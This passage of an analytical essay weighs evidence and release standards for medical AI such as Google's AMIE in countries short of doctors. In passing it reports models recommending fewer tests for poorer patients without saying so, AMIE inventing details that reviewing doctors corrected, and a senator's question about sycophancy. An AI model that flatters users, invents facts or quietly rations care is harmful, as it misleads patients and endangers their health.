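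The team also asked patients how they were doing after their visits. Among patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool might produce a difference too small to detect. The fall in errors is still some of the best evidence for Natarajan's general idea, because it comes from ordinary visits in a country short of doctors. But the patients already had access to a clinic with trained staff, and the companies that built and used the tool ran the study.

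Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned them to work through written cases with or without GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Those with the model scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who had only conventional resources such as internet searches. This very large effect suggests that AI could improve the care given by doctors whom patients can already see, but the trial involved no patients and so did not measure health outcomes. The training may also have contributed to the effect, and a health system would have to pay for it.

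Researchers in Rwanda collected about 5,600 questions from 101 community health workers, the workers villagers are most likely to meet, and had five language models and local clinicians answer a sample. Reviewers rated the models' answers higher than the clinicians' on all 11 criteria, and each model answer cost less than a cent, hundreds of times less than a clinician's. Health workers like these could be the go-betweens who make AI usable in villages without good phones. The study did not measure whether the health workers used the answers well or whether their patients recovered.

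### Other languages and other patients

The Rwandan researchers also tested the models in Kinyarwanda, the national language. The answers were slightly worse than in English but still better than the clinicians'. This is hopeful because Kinyarwanda has far less text online than English. But a health worker's written question is easier to interpret than a patient's spoken description of pain, and success in one language does not show that the models would work in the many others Natarajan's system would need.

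Models can lack local medical knowledge even when the questions are in English. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) is a set of about 15,000 English-language questions gathered from 16 African countries. The models tested did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on the American exam questions for which Med-PaLM became known. Small models that could run on a device struggled to pass. Models have improved a great deal since, but the gap between large and small ones matters because Natarajan's hope for a cheap service rested partly on small models.

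A model may also treat two patients with the same symptoms differently. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and basic tests or none more often for those described as poorer. Sometimes a cheaper plan is the right advice for someone who cannot pay. But if a model makes that choice without telling the patient, the patient may miss a test that the family would have found a way to afford.

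## How much evidence should come before release

None of these studies shows that medical AI would be safe for people who use it without a doctor, and Natarajan does not say that they do. The fifth premise is that developers can show a system is safe and useful before they release it. That work is still to come, and whether they can do it depends on how much evidence is enough and who is available to gather it.

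### Natarajan's conditions

In June 2024 Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that when to release such systems was probably the biggest question keeping him up at night. His team had shown in its papers what AMIE could do, but he said that "capability does not mean reliability in the field". He compared the way forward to testing a new drug, with conversations with patient actors as the laboratory work. Trials with real patients would follow in phases, first to test whether the system is safe and later whether it helps. He said there were "clearly no shortcuts", but hoped the process would take much less than ten years.

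Natarajan saw patients' health as the final test. In August 2023, Labenz suggested giving people the system and seeing whether they ended up healthier. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that this was a very reasonable approach and proposed a controlled trial of people's health after six months or a year.

Natarajan gave a moral and a strategic reason for patience. He comes from a part of the world that is "almost always further behind", and he thought it wrong to take untested technology and "dump" it there. He also said that health care moves "at the speed of trust" and that shortcuts could set the field back by decades, so careful testing would bring the AI doctor sooner. He offered no evidence for this prediction, but the moral reason doesn't depend on it.

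The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, but Google had moved AMIE to a different underlying model by the time of the Boston study. Eric Lehman of OpenEvidence, a medical search company, told the South Park Commons panel that doctors might get to use Med-PaLM 2 only once Med-PaLM 10 was out. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, while a patient can ask a chatbot anything. Natarajan made a similar point in 2023, saying that regulators' rules for medical software were designed for programs that did one task within known limits.

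Regulators could approve a fixed version of a model, which would soon be out of date, or let developers swap in any new model that passes an agreed set of tests. The second option would be faster, but it requires tests that predict how patients will fare. The Oxford study suggests that testing the model alone may not predict this.

### Which doctors set the bar

Natarajan told the same panel that AI should meet roughly the bar set for human doctors. He worried that a single mistake could cause an uproar over a system that was helping people overall. But in the same answer he called for rigorous evidence and "the gold standards of medicine". This is consistent with "no shortcuts", because a system can be allowed some mistakes and still need strong evidence that it meets the bar.

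Such proof requires a large trial. Suppose doctors and the AI system each make a dangerous mistake in one consultation out of 1,000. A trial would need roughly 16,000 consultations with doctors and 16,000 with the AI to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that the AI's rate is less than double the doctors'. A trial of that size is possible, since the Nairobi trial covered almost 40,000 visits, but the Boston study had only 100 patients.

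Equal accuracy may not mean equal safety. Heejin Jeong, a former engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo, pointed out to the panel that a person and an AI system could each be right 98% of the time but wrong about very different cases. If the AI's few mistakes were concentrated in illnesses that kill quickly, the overall figure would not show it. Natarajan replied that developers should aim for the best outcomes instead of imitating human reasoning. That is sensible, but it means a trial has to report outcomes for different illnesses as well as the average.

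It is harder to say which humans the system should match, and Natarajan has used two standards. In 2024 he wanted evidence that AI was better than the standard of care, which he says is nothing in some places. On the panel he referred to the bar for practising medicine, which is closer to a licensing requirement. The two standards are close in Boston. But in a village in Bihar, a system could meet the first by being much better than the local informal provider and still fail the second because it falls well short of a qualified doctor. He has not said which standard he would apply there, though his hopes for people without doctors depend on it.

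### Testing uses up doctors

Natarajan himself identified the main obstacle to his plan, which is that even safety tests take doctors away from other work. A doctor has to be ready to step in at once if AMIE tells a patient something wrong. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that the necessary doctors were available only in the Western world, so Google was starting with well-resourced health organisations. As a result, the places with the greatest need will be the last to get local evidence.

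In Boston, live supervision was added to the normal appointment, so each patient took more clinical time than usual. Brodeur and colleagues call such supervision "resource intensive" but suggest it can serve as a gold standard for safety. That is a fair defence for 100 patients, but supervision for 16,000, at an assumed half an hour each, would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one doctor.

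The Boston study's results are hard to apply to poorer places because of how it selected its patients, and supervision can distort them further. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that patients who knew a doctor was watching were less likely to confront AMIE with things they had read online, and such material can make a language model's answers less safe. The same number of mistakes could also do far more harm to people who, unlike the Boston patients, have no appointment afterwards.

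Natarajan's claim about where doctors are available was too sweeping, though. When clinicians use the tool themselves, as they did in Nairobi, they also supervise it, so a poorer country can host the trial. The obstacle he described applies mainly to systems that talk directly to patients, but those are the systems that could reach people who have no clinician.

### Approval after the conversation

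Google's partial answer is to let a doctor check the AI's work later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which Natarajan co-authored, describes a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history without giving a diagnosis or personal advice. A second AI component screens each reply and rewrites any that contain either. AMIE then drafts medical notes and a message to the patient. A doctor reviews both, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor remains responsible for the advice but doesn't have to be present during the chat.

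The team tested this on 60 scripted cases with patient actors. For comparison, two groups of American clinicians took histories under the same restriction. One group was made up of early-career doctors, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether AMIE or a person had taken the history.

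| Share of cases, or of warning signs | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no personal medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Covered listed warning signs | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer accepted the message | 93% | 93% | 80% |

The clinicians had not been trained to work in this unusual way, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a measure of clinicians' ability in real practice.

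Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text took in the earlier AMIE study. A doctor who could manage 30 such consultations a day could review about 50. The least developed countries in Knight and colleagues' study had 3.8 doctors per 10,000 people. If all of those doctors did nothing but review AMIE's work, it would be like having 6.3 doctors per 10,000, still far below the study's benchmark of 23.8 for adequate coverage. The true saving may be smaller, because talking to a patient is usually quicker than typing. Reviewers also rejected one message in 15, and those patients would still need a consultation.

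Natarajan had hoped for a larger saving. In May 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that editing a model's draft might cut the time a doctor spent on documentation from ten minutes to one or two. AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and many of the doctors' edits simply shortened them. In interviews, the reviewing doctors said the work took considerable effort. Shorter notes would probably make reviewing faster, so the saving could exceed 40%.

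The doctors' checks did not clearly improve AMIE's advice. Their edits made its diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. Natarajan had earlier cited radiology research in which reports drafted by AI and edited by radiologists tended to be better than those by either alone, but that did not happen here. A doctor's approval still leaves someone accountable, but it may protect patients less than they assume. However, the scores may understate the benefit, since the doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented and sometimes added advice to seek more urgent care.

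The rule against personal advice could also delay emergency care. It covered tests, treatments and referrals, so taken literally it would stop AMIE from telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital at once. A version for real patients would need an exception for emergencies.

Delayed approval helps more with distance than with the shortage of doctors. A doctor in Kerala could approve advice for patients in Bihar, if someone solved the problems of language and licensing. ASHABot, an Indian chatbot that Vedadi and colleagues describe, uses experts more sparingly. It answers community health workers' questions on WhatsApp and passes the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. If only one question in ten needed an expert, the saving in experts' time would be far greater than 40%. But the software has to identify those questions correctly, and in Boston, Brodeur and colleagues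 found no link between AMIE's confidence and the accuracy of its diagnoses.

### The case for releasing sooner

In the June 2024 interview, Labenz made the case to Natarajan for releasing AMIE quickly. He said that many people "literally can't do better than AMIE today". He thought people judge it unfit for anyone because they compare it with the care he might get at Stanford, which most of the world can't access. He asked when releasing it would become a moral obligation, and said he could not imagine reaching 2027 without a system that people were morally obliged to release. Saab said that when he joined Google, he had asked much the same thing, wondering why an AI doctor couldn't be free if general chatbots were.

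Labenz was right that waiting can also harm people. Someone who dies of an untreated infection while a trial is under way elsewhere is not counted in the trial's safety results. If a system would prevent 50 deaths a year per million users and cause five, each year of delay results in 45 more deaths per million. But nobody knows the real numbers, and if they were reversed, releasing the system would be wrong by the same calculation. There is an obligation to release a system only if there is good reason to believe that its benefits exceed its harms, and in 2024 the evidence for AMIE came from tests with actors playing patients.

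Natarajan had also told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that these systems sometimes become more harmful or unsafe the less their users know. That is a reason to expect more harm among the people Labenz was thinking of, since a nurse may notice a wrong dose but a patient with nobody to ask probably won't.

General chatbots strengthen Labenz's case. In the same 2023 interview, Natarajan said the "genie is kind of already out of the bottle" because people were already taking medical questions to GPT-4. Google's caution about AMIE also achieves less than it seems to, since, as Vedadi and colleagues note, the company already makes the underlying Gemini models generally available to customers. People can describe their symptoms to a similar model without AMIE's structured interview or a doctor's approval. Withholding AMIE does not protect them from untested medical advice, and it may leave them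 with a worse source of it.

Many people already use general chatbots, but they would probably trust a product presented as a doctor more, and some might skip a clinic visit because of it. Widespread chatbot use is therefore a better reason to change the trials than to abandon them. Researchers should compare a medical system with what patients do now, including asking a chatbot. A health ministry could also introduce the system district by district in random order, with doctors on call by phone. Some people would get it early, and researchers could compare their districts with those still waiting.

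### The case for waiting

The criticism of Google itself concerned the use of Med-PaLM 2 in American hospitals, not access in poor countries. In August 2023, after reports that hospitals were testing the model, US senator Mark Warner (2023) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He feared that "premature deployment of unproven technology" could erode trust in medicine, worsen racial disparities and lead to more errors. His 12 questions included whether Google had tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and whether patients would know that their hospital was using it and be able to refuse.

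Warner noted that, by Google's own research, the model's answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant information than doctors' answers did. Google's defenders can reply that doctors did better on only this one of nine measures, and that reviewers thought the model's answers less likely to cause harm. Natarajan had said in May that such models were not ready for use without expert supervision, so his view was close to Warner's. Most of Warner's questions were requests for disclosure, which need not delay a careful release by much. The question about refusing is harder to answer where there are no doctors, because a patient with no good alternative is hardly free to refuse.

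Greg Corrado, who had recruited Natarajan to Google, told the Wall Street Journal in July 2023 that he did not feel the technology was "yet at a place where I would want it" in his family's care (Fortune, 2023). But he also said that it expanded the places in health care where AI could be useful "by 10-fold", according to Inquirer's *Google medical chatbot under hospital testing*. The Journal had also seen an internal Google email, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Google tests ChatGPT competitor at Mayo Clinic*, which said that an AI medical assistant could be "of tremendous value" in countries with fewer doctors.

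Corrado said "yet" and did not recommend the technology for anyone else's family. The email, as quoted, described what such an assistant could do and did not propose releasing it untested. It would be unfair to Corrado to conclude from these remarks that Google thought the technology good enough for poor countries but not for its own executives.

The World Health Organization's guidance of January 2024 addresses large AI models in health generally, not Natarajan's argument. Adam (2024) reported the agency's concern for people in lower-income countries in *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns*. The medical imaging news site AuntMinnie gives one of WHO's examples, in which a model summarises treatment for a poor country's health ministry and reproduces an approach that suits only rich countries. Testing first in rich countries would make such mistakes harder to notice.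 Using local guidelines, as Liévin and colleagues propose, might prevent them, but only local tests could confirm that.

WHO also wants governments to apply laws and regulations to medical uses of these models "irrespective of the risk or benefit", according to UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. On that view, the rules should apply even where the need for care is great. The guidance also asks governments to invest in computing power and public data sets for developers, which could help poorer countries build and test their own systems.

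A more general objection is that "better than nothing" sets a lower standard for the poor. A company could defend almost any product that way, and patients harmed by the product might have little chance of compensation. A government with a cheap AI service might also feel less pressure to hire doctors. Natarajan shares at least part of this objection, since he refuses to "dump" untested technology on poor regions.

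A defender of earlier release can reply that treating people equally doesn't always mean making the same decision for them. Someone with a good doctor would lose by switching to a mediocre AI system, while someone with no doctor might gain. A rule to release a system wherever it leaves patients better off could therefore allow it in Bihar but not in Boston, and insisting on Boston's standard could deny people in Bihar something that would help them. This is a good argument for accepting a less capable system where care is poor, but not for accepting weaker evidence, because villagers in Bihar have at least as much reason as patients in Boston to want someone to check that the system would leave them better off.
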